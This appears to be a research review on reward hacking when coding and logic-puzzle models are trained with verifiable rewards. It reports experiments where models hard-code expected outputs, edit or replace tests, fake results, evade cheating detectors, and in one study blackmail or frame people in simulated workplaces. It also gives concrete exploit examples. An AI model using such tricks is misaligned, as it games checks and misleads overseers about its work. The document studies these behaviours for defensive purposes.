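Zhang, Yan and colleagues found that invalid tests can cancel most of the benefit of harder tests. Their system normally discards about 30% of the generated tests because the inputs break the rules of the problem. When they left those tests in and used a pass-or-fail reward, the score fell from 67.8% to 66.0%, only 0.6 points above the score with the dataset's original tests. About 10% of the tests that passed the filter were still invalid.

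The faults in MBPP+ may have hindered the stricter arm of Zhang's experiment in the same way. That arm rejected more wrong programs, but it also rejected correct ones, such as solutions to the capital-letters task. A test suite with fewer faults might have produced a larger held-out benefit, but only about 7% of rewards went to wrong code, so the possible benefit was limited.

The effect of model size is harder to assess because the larger models also trained on harder tasks, and none of these experiments varied size and difficulty separately. Larger models may still make errors that MBPP's tests miss. Zhang also had two much stronger models write programs for MBPP. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and 13.6% of MiMo-v2.5-Pro's failed the extra tests, close to the 15.3% for the small Qwen model before training. The stronger models could be making fewer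 real mistakes, though, because faulty extra tests may account for a larger share of their failures.

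## Training where the tested cases are visible

A model that can see the test cases that decide its reward can copy the expected answers, but it won't necessarily do so. MBPP's prompts include three tests, yet Zhang found no special-casing in three small models trained on MBPP tasks. The clearest evidence that training can teach a model to copy answers comes from logic puzzles.

### A rule or a list of answers

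Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short rule that produces these labels from features of the trains, such as car colour.

Suppose train0 goes east and has a red car called car0, while train1 goes west and has a blue car called car1. Each of these three answers gives the right labels:

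```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).
```

In this notation, `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". The first answer gives a general rule that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The second just lists the labels from the prompt. The third is equivalent to that list, though written as a rule, because only train0 has car0. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle by listing the eastbound trains, and GPT-5 answered another with a rule that named specific cars, joined by "or".

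Helff and colleagues suggest that models may write the list as a rule because of pressure to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is that the instructions ask for a rule, and a list in that form comes closer to following them. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

A checker that compares only the labels accepts all three answers. Helff and colleagues use isomorphic perturbation testing to distinguish the genuine rule from the lists.

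1. The model gives one answer to the original puzzle.
2. The checker runs this answer on the original trains and compares the labels.
3. A program copies the puzzle and gives every train and car a new name. The colours and other features stay the same, as does which car belongs to which train.
4. The checker runs the same answer, unchanged, on the copy.
5. If the answer passes on the original and fails on the copy, it depended on the names.

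In the copy, train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1. The colour rule still labels t1 as eastbound, but both lists fail because they use the old names. Such answers are a form of special-casing that Helff and colleagues call "reward shortcuts".

The method misses some shortcuts because it adds no new trains. If the intended rule is about car length, but the eastbound trains in one puzzle are also the only ones with red cars, a rule based on colour passes both checks. So does a long answer that describes each eastbound train by its features instead of its name.

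### The same model under two checkers

To test whether the checker causes special-casing, Helff and colleagues trained the same model twice on these puzzles with RLVR. They started from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of an open model saved before its developers applied reinforcement learning. The runs lasted about 500 steps each and differed only in the checker that set the reward. One checker compared labels on the original puzzle, and the other used the renamed copy.

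In the run with the label-only checker, the two scores, each out of 10, stayed close until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The model could read every train's name and label in both runs, so visible cases alone were not enough to produce special-casing. The checker also had to accept copied answers. The reward can't reinforce lists of copied labels until the model writes some, which may be why the gap took 250 steps to appear.

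This is direct evidence that a checker can cause special-casing, but it comes from one run per checker, with one 7-billion-parameter model and one type of puzzle. A second pair of runs might diverge earlier or later, or by a different amount.

### Which existing models list the answers

Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with one answer per puzzle. OpenAI doesn't publish full details of its training, so the table marks its models' use of RLVR as presumed. The last column gives the share of the 250 hardest puzzles for which the model found a rule that also worked after renaming.

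| Model | Trained with RLVR | Special-cased answers | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed yes | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumed yes | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumed yes | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumed yes | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumed yes | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
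| Ministral-3 14B | No | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumed no | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Presumed no | 0 | 1% |

None of the eight models without RLVR special-cased any puzzles. Five of these models are missing from the table or appear there only in another size. Among the models with RLVR, GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of the special-cased answers and two Olmo models produced none, so RLVR doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

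On the hardest puzzles, a label-only checker would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5-nano's answers and about 50% of GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 found far more genuine rules.

More than nine in ten special-cased answers came from the harder half of the levels. GPT-5-mini special-cased more when it reasoned for longer, giving 0, 32 and 84 such answers at low, medium and high effort. It also found many more genuine rules, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped it find both kinds of answer.

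### Comparing sibling models

The survey can't isolate the effect of RLVR, even between GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, because the models also differ in size, age and training data. GPT-4o solved almost none of the hardest puzzles but never listed the answers, so failing to find a rule isn't enough to make a model list them.

The two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models are a closer comparison, since Olmo-3.1 had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 but more RLVR. A difference of 13 cases to none in 1,000 puzzles is unlikely to be chance. But Olmo-3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles, 81% compared with 99%, so the extra training changed more than its tendency to special-case.

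*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Both worked as agents on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code.

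V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 3.9% and 22.3%. The breakdown by task type is less reliable because it includes rates as low as 0.4%, even though a single exploit in the roughly 60 steps tested for each type would be 1.7%.

In most of these exploits, R1-Zero faked or skipped steps or tampered with the evaluation rather than special-casing. In one run, it exploited a visible checker rather than visible answers. It read the script that would check its work, which never opened the trained model it had to submit, so it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

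Thaman presents the comparison as observational. R1-Zero was trained without supervised fine-tuning, so the difference could partly reflect what that stage would have provided, such as examples of how to carry out a task properly. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to raise the rate this much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, and neither exploited the standard tasks, though both exploited the harder versions in 1–2% of cases.

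The Olmo 3 family allows cleaner comparisons because its developers released the model after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints to study output diversity rather than special-casing. One of them was trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on code, and another was trained the same way for more steps. Running a special-casing benchmark on these checkpoints would show much more directly when special-casing appears.

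The starting model matters in new training experiments too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two models from late 2024, before RLVR became a standard part of training, so that habits from earlier reinforcement learning can't influence the results. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking. They suspect that hacking doesn't readily generalize across coding problems in Qwen 3 models, whereas it generalizes much more easily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models after supervised fine-tuning.

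### From logic rules to programs

The train puzzles resemble coding tasks because a logic rule is a short program that a machine can run. But copying is unusually easy in these puzzles, since the prompt contains every case the checker uses and a list of names is enough to pass. Ordinary test suites often include hidden inputs as well.

Coding tasks also differ from the train puzzles in that they normally describe the intended function, so a capable model can write the program without looking at the tests. In the puzzles, the model has to infer the rule from the labelled examples. If it can't find one, it can still use those examples to list the answers.

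Similar copying does occur in ordinary code. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for a programming-contest problem whose only test was also the worked example in its statement. The program checked whether the input was the sequence 3, 6, 4, 5, 9 and, if so, printed the sample answer. It printed zeros for every other input, which was described in a code comment as "blatantly wrong but concise".

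Fu and colleagues removed problems of this kind from their training data to prevent hacking, so their training results don't show how often the model would have learned the trick. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) also reports that rewards based on a few public tests favour programs that fail private ones, but it calls all such programs reward hacking, even those that fail because of honest mistakes. Hacking may also spread between tasks, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) found it on ordinary coding problems after RLVR.

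### When a failed test is misleading

Feedback on failed tests also reveals tested cases, and *Bridging Online and Offline RL* examines what happens when that feedback is wrong. The team used programming-contest problems with several visible tests each. In each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests whose outputs differed, so a correct program would fail both. The model still saw one failed visible test after each attempt, and the team evaluated its programs on the unaltered hidden tests.

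GPT-5's programs were correct 82.4% of the time at first and 71.4% of the time after one revision. Its accuracy then went up and down, ending at 78.1% after eight revisions. The model tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test, so it often undid the damage from a swapped test when given a valid one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after one revision and to 51.2% after eight.

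In one case, the task was to decide whether a number is prime, and a swapped test gave True as the answer for 0. The model's previous program correctly returned False for 0, but the model added a special case that returned True, with a comment attributing it to the feedback. Earlier feedback had already led the model to stop treating 2 as prime.

The researchers counted a revision as hacking if the model changed its program to pass a swapped test it had just seen, and the new program also passed all the unaltered visible tests. They divided these revisions into three main types. In hard-coding, the model adds the wrong answer for a specific input. In logic overfitting, it changes a more general part of the program to fit the wrong test. In semantic drifting, it solves a different problem, often because it concludes that it misread the original one.

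The next table gives the counts for two 8-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, out of about 23,500 revisions each. "Swapped tests included" means the training data also contained misleading feedback.

| Model | Hard-coding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Total, including other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before | 9 | 26 | 25 | 61 |
| R1-Distill, after | 40 | 70 | 82 | 196 |
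| R1-Distill, swapped tests included | 23 | 45 | 45 | 119 |
| Qwen3, before | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| Qwen3, after | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| Qwen3, swapped tests included | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

Part of the increase could come from the models getting better at coding, because a revision counts only if the program passes all the unaltered visible tests. But Qwen3's first-attempt accuracy rose by only about a fifth, while its hard-coding count rose sixfold.

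Because the reward came from hidden tests, copying a visible answer wasn't enough to earn it. The team hypothesizes that the models learned to follow feedback without questioning it because feedback during training was normally correct. The results with swapped tests in the training data support this. Qwen3 hacked far less often, and its accuracy on the misleading problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, instead of falling from 47.0% to 41.4% as it did without them.

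### Changing only what the model can see

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of test visibility on coding models during training, so the size of that effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to train the same model twice with the same tasks, tests and reward, letting it read the tests that set its reward in only one of the runs. They could then compare how often the model special-cased in each run.

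The nearest comparison is in *RLEF* (2024), which trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to revise their programs. One version saw the results of public tests between attempts, and the other was only told to try again. With up to three attempts, the version with feedback solved 16.0% of the test problems and the version without it solved 10.9%, compared with 10.2% before training. Both versions had the same reward, but they differed in more than feedback, because only the version with feedback stopped as soon as a program passed the public tests. The experiment also measured how many problems were solved, not how often programs special-cased the tested inputs.

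Test feedback is therefore useful, and hiding it has a drawback. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, found a similar benefit without further training. When a model could see its previous wrong answer, adding feedback reduced the rate at which it repeated that answer from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over coding and mathematics problems.

The misleading-feedback experiment allows another indirect comparison. The team first trained its models to write single programs without feedback, then trained them to revise programs. The table shows the share of first-attempt accuracy that each model lost over eight revisions with swapped tests.

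| Stage of training | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10% | 17% |
| After training without feedback | 6% | 3% |
| After further training with failed tests shown | 12% | 12% |

Both models became more vulnerable to misleading tests after training with feedback. This fits the team's hypothesis, but the models in the last row also had more training overall, so the visibility of the tested cases wasn't the only difference.

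Several studies have varied what trained models can see. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), adding the tests to the prompt led models to pass 213 to 230 more problems. When the prompt also told them not to use the tests, the gain was almost the same, 211 to 227. These figures don't measure special-casing, because a model that has read the tests could pass more of them either by understanding the task better or by copying the expected answers.

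*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents that added features to existing software, with or without access to the tests for earlier features. Access raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. The tests for the new feature stayed hidden in both conditions, so the agents couldn't copy expected answers from them.

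Thaman's benchmark gives more direct evidence that access to files affects hacking. Restricting which files agents could read reduced exploits by about 37%. But the agents were already trained, so this doesn't show what they would have learned if those files had been hidden during training.

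## What the model brings to training: earlier examples, instructions and penalties

Training can reinforce copying test answers into a program only if the model sometimes does it, and a model that can read the tests may never do so. How often a model tries this at the start of reinforcement learning depends on its earlier training. Developers can change that earlier training, or they can use instructions and penalties to counteract cheating during reinforcement learning.

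### How rare a hack can be at the start

A hack that is very rare at the start of training can still become dominant. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its program, but not that the program could replace this function by defining its own `run_tests()`.

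Before training, the model tried the hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would turn up about once every four steps. In every run, the model learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it used the hack to pass with a wrong program in 79% of its answers to new problems.

How often a model hacks before training doesn't alone determine when hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two sizes of Qwen3. For each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one, and it varied between repeats of the same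 run.

Giving the model more attempts per problem made hacking start earlier. One reason is that a model that hacks once in a thousand attempts will hack at least once on 1.6% of problems if it gets 16 attempts at each, and on 6.2% if it gets 64. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from a few small runs and used it to choose a better order for the same problems, which let training run almost twice as long before hacking became dominant.

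### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code*, from March 2026, examines where the first hacks come from. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a space for the expression, and another contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can also change the target or rewrite the test. Most of the reward depends on whether the returned test passes, and a small part depends on correct formatting. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle to see whether the model cheated.

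In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model tried a few combinations, concluded that it couldn't find a solution, and replaced the test with a function that always returns True. Another changed the target to 175, the value of 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

The team used GRPO to train eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles instead.

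Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers. The team did this with 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't solve the puzzle.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80 to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20% in two smaller models, and stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero, so the examples caused the cheating in that model, rather than fine-tuning in general.

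The share of cheating examples mattered as well. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheats. Models that saw a larger share generally started cheating earlier. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three levels, although it had stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning. The 5% set had only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original data, so the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number.

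### From altering tests to copying answers

Models that had learned to cheat on these puzzles went on to special-case ordinary coding problems. The team gave them HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, held out the rest, and used GPT-5-nano to judge whether each program had copied its answers from the visible tests.

Among the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still only 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning, so the reward must account for most of that increase. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates for the three models were between 10% and 14%.

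The visible tests for one function, `sum_squares`, expected 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. Qwen3-8B wrote a program that returned those answers for those two lists and 0 for anything else. The puzzles had rewarded altering the target or the test, which doesn't involve a table of answers. The team concludes that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one specific trick.

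The new problems did resemble the puzzles in some ways. They used the same two-file layout, and the prompt specified that only the test function would count. The percentages also include only programs that passed the visible tests, so they would rise if the models became worse at honest coding. But this is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because for the share to go from 4% to 41% without any more hacks, the number of honest passes would have to fall by 94%.

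### Why some models resist

EleutherAI's researchers had much less success getting models to hack, even though they put hints about the exploits in their problem descriptions. They worked mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and tested single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and different mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests had missed.

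The team then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

This doesn't mean that Qwen 3 models are generally resistant, since Qwen3-4B learned to replace `run_tests()` in every run. That hack worked on every problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits needed a particular flaw in the checker. A hack that earned a reward on one problem would often have failed on the next. This may be why the models learned so slowly.

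GPT-OSS doesn't always learn to hack more easily either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) fine-tuned models on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described three hacks. It then trained them on programming-contest problems without mentioning the hacks in the prompts. Two Olmo 3 models learned to hack, but two GPT-OSS models didn't.

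Yet GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026). They used more varied coding tasks and ordered them to encourage exploration. They also trained Kimi K2.5, whose most common hack on one group of tasks was to hard-code the expected outputs.

Ordinary sampling can easily miss exploits while they are still rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to look for them earlier. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, then give some of the copy's reasoning to the original model and check whether the original then writes an exploit. Early in training, the resulting estimates of the exploit rate are too low by orders of magnitude, so they can't be used as absolute rates.

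### What the remedies cost

*Countdown-Code* tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had become most prone to cheating, and measured their effect on both cheating and honest solutions.

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the best result |
| Penalise detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
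| Mild instruction not to alter the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Ask for cheating in training, then remove the request | Almost none without the request | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Under the strict instruction, the model mostly stopped cheating but also stopped solving the puzzles, so a low rate of cheating is not enough to show that a remedy worked.

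Removing the cheating examples requires a reliable check of every answer, but only once, before training. The original filter couldn't catch them because it used the same test that those answers had passed by cheating. Penalties require a reliable check throughout training. Checking was easy for the puzzles because any cheating changes a file, and a simple comparison can detect the change. A program that special-cases the tested inputs may leave every other file untouched, so the same comparison could miss it.

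The penalties reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and larger penalties worked better. They also reduced hacking on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Even with the largest penalty, cheating still earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0.

GRPO's formula may explain why this was still enough. Suppose one answer in a group of eight cheats and the other seven fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so, leaving aside the reward for formatting, the cheating answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25, and the penalty has no effect on that group.

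Now suppose the group has three honest solutions, one cheating answer and four failures. Without a penalty, the cheating answer's advantage is +1.00. If the penalty cuts its reward to 0.25, its advantage falls to −0.33. The penalty discourages cheating only when the group also contains honest solutions. This model could solve most of the puzzles, but the same penalty might do little on tasks that a model almost never solves.

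### Penalties from imperfect detectors

Wong and colleagues tested penalties that cancelled the whole reward for passing, running each method three times. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed near zero, and the models became better at honest coding than models trained without the loophole. With a detector that made random errors 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of the three runs. Less accurate detectors also hurt coding performance, because they penalised honest programs.

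The team also tried discarding the flagged programs instead of penalising them. Discarding harmed coding performance slightly less at the same accuracy but was worse at preventing hacking. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded programs and in one that penalised them.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later and larger study by the same team, reported worse results for realistic detectors. It used ten runs per method and 400 training steps instead of 200. One detector was a language model judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With either detector, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Detectors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were no more accurate before training.

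The models learned to write hacks that the detectors missed, which matches Egashira and colleagues' finding that consistent errors do more harm than random ones.

A detector that makes random errors is accurate enough if honest attempts still earn more than hacks on average. In the later study, a program earned 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing, and lost 3 if it was flagged. As a rough calculation, if the detector is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time earns more, with an average of 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

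By the same arithmetic, hacking and honest attempts would earn the same reward if honest attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If honest attempts succeeded less often, hacking would earn more. This may help explain why the team found that adding easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a detector.

### Telling the model not to cheat

Instructions are easier to add than detectors, but training still rewards the behavior they forbid. Yudelson and Ivanov added strong warnings partway through training, after GPT-OSS had learned to hack. One warning described hard-coding expected outputs as "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Hacking and reward both fell for a while and then rose again. The model's output in the transcripts contained no mention of the warnings.

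Training the model beforehand to follow a rule doesn't reliably prevent hacking either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. They used artificial documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the principles. They then trained both this model and the original on coding tasks that rewarded hacking.

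The original model's hacking rate on impossible versions of LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the principles also learned to hack, and continuing to reward the principles during the second stage didn't reduce their hacking. The earlier training had some lasting effect, since these models still hacked less than the original on short text tasks unlike the coding environments.

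### Asking for the hack

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on hard-coding in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MBPP problems, each with one visible test and an example program that just returned the expected answer. They added an instruction to each prompt, such as to write code that works only on the given test and fails on other inputs. After training, they removed the instruction and checked the model's programs on the visible test and two others.

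Models trained with such an instruction hard-coded less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same examples without one. With two of the four instructions tested, the model did better than before fine-tuning, although every training example was hard-coded. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned useful things from the examples, such as correct syntax. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, worked much less well.

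Their explanation is that the request removes the pressure to learn hard-coding as a habit. If the model already hard-codes when asked, training doesn't have to change it much to match the examples. They also give a simple mathematical version. Let h be the rate of hard-coding in the examples and s the untrained model's rate when it sees the instruction. If a fraction k of the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction, then

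change in hard-coding without the instruction = k(h − s).

Suppose every training example is hard-coded and k is 1. If the untrained model follows the instruction 90% of the time, training with the instruction raises its rate of hard-coding without it by only 10 percentage points. If training didn't include the instruction, that rate would rise by 100 points for a model that started at zero.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. For another model, Mixtral, instructions that produced more hard-coding before training generally gave better protection, with a correlation of 0.57. But none of the instructions made Qwen2-7B hard-code before training, so s is zero and the formula predicts no protection, yet the instructions still protected it. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model hadn't been trained to follow instructions. That may explain why it didn't hard-code when instructed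 to, but not why the instructions gave protection.

The method requires developers to know which behaviour to ask for, and early experiments suggest that its protection weakens with longer training. Qwen2.5-7B also became more willing to hard-code on request after inoculation.

In those experiments, the example programs stayed the same whatever the instruction. In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes what the model writes, so asking for the hack tends to make the model discover it sooner. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B learned to hack fastest when the prompt asked for it.

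The results there have been less consistent. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated on nearly every puzzle while the prompt described the loophole, and on almost none after the team removed the description. Wong and colleagues got only modest protection. In some of their runs, the model hacked little once the instruction was gone, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. Their most protective instruction described the loophole exactly, as the one in *Countdown-Code* did, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

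### Misconduct beyond the tests

Rewarding hacks may also lead a model to misbehave in unrelated situations, but results differ on how much. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems that it could pass by hard-coding answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned these hacks also behaved worse in simulated workplaces, where they could frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation, prevented this misconduct, while fine-tuning it beforehand on documents with a similar message made the misconduct worse. Golechha and colleagues found such misconduct only in some models and tests, and saw no clear benefit from inoculation. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct, even though their models hacked often. Inoculation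 may also fail to prevent some misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious still misbehaved when given some other instructions, including harmless ones.

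## What current coding agents do when handed tests

Experiments on a commercial coding agent can establish how often it special-cases tests under given conditions, but not whether it learned to do so from human code, example answers or rewards. Researchers can observe only the finished agent, whereas with a model they train themselves, they can change one part of the training and measure the effect. The instructions and tools around the model also affect the result.

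### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes the model's abilities and the evaluations run before release, has a section called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The company had noticed the model writing special cases to pass tests in coding tools such as Claude Code. Most often, the model wrote programs that returned the expected test values directly. Sometimes it changed the failing tests to match its program's output.

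The model typically special-cased tests only after it had tried several general solutions, run the tests, seen them fail and debugged its code. It did this when it couldn't find a complete solution, when the tests conflicted, or when an edge case didn't fit the general rule. Anthropic had missed the behaviour in user testing because it was rare in normal use. Instructing the model to write robust, general solutions made it even rarer.

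GRPO would strongly reinforce this habit on hard tasks. But a model could also have learned from human programmers to patch a persistent failure, so we can't tell the cause from the pattern alone.

The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, uses "hard-coding" and "special-casing" differently from most research papers. Anthropic calls it hard-coding when a program directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing when a program is not general enough (quoted by Taucher, 2025, in a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean). Special-casing could therefore include shortcuts that never mention a test input.

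The same card reported results for "Impossible Tasks" in Claude Code, but some of the numbers in the original May 2025 version were wrong. Anthropic published the correct numbers on August 5, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, and updated the original card on September 2.

By September 2026, Anthropic was worried about more than special-casing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

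### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking coding tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and having Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. Agents were instructed to follow the description over the tests, so they could pass only by cheating. In one illustration, the task is to write `is_prime`, but a test requires False for 7. A program with the line `if x == 7: return False` passes.

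The benchmark has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected output of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output. Agents could read and edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited editing them. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents had a full set of tools on SWE-bench and none on LiveCodeBench, so the two sets differ in more than the kind of problem. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Models that did better on the original benchmarks generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

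The agents cheated in four ways: they special-cased the tested inputs, edited the tests, redefined the comparison so that any value counted as equal, or had the program record earlier calls so that it could give a different answer to the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, and the others still mostly edited the tests.

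If the tests contain a single wrong expected value, the agent can pass them by adding just one special case to the program. When two tests require different outputs for the same input, no function of that input can pass both, so the program has to detect which test is running or the agent has to interfere with the comparison.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the agents' options. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to "carve out" code to pass. In a separate experiment, the agent could end the run at once by submitting a phrase requesting human help.

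| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser to strictest prompt | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% | – |
| Looser to stricter prompt | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | – | 55% to 50% |
| Adding an option to stop | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect |

A model that obeys a wrong test under the loosest prompt is partly doing what the prompt asked. That can't fully explain the high rates, because GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that asked them only to follow the specification. The strictest prompt and the option to stop both give the model an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests, which seems to have mattered a great deal for OpenAI's models.

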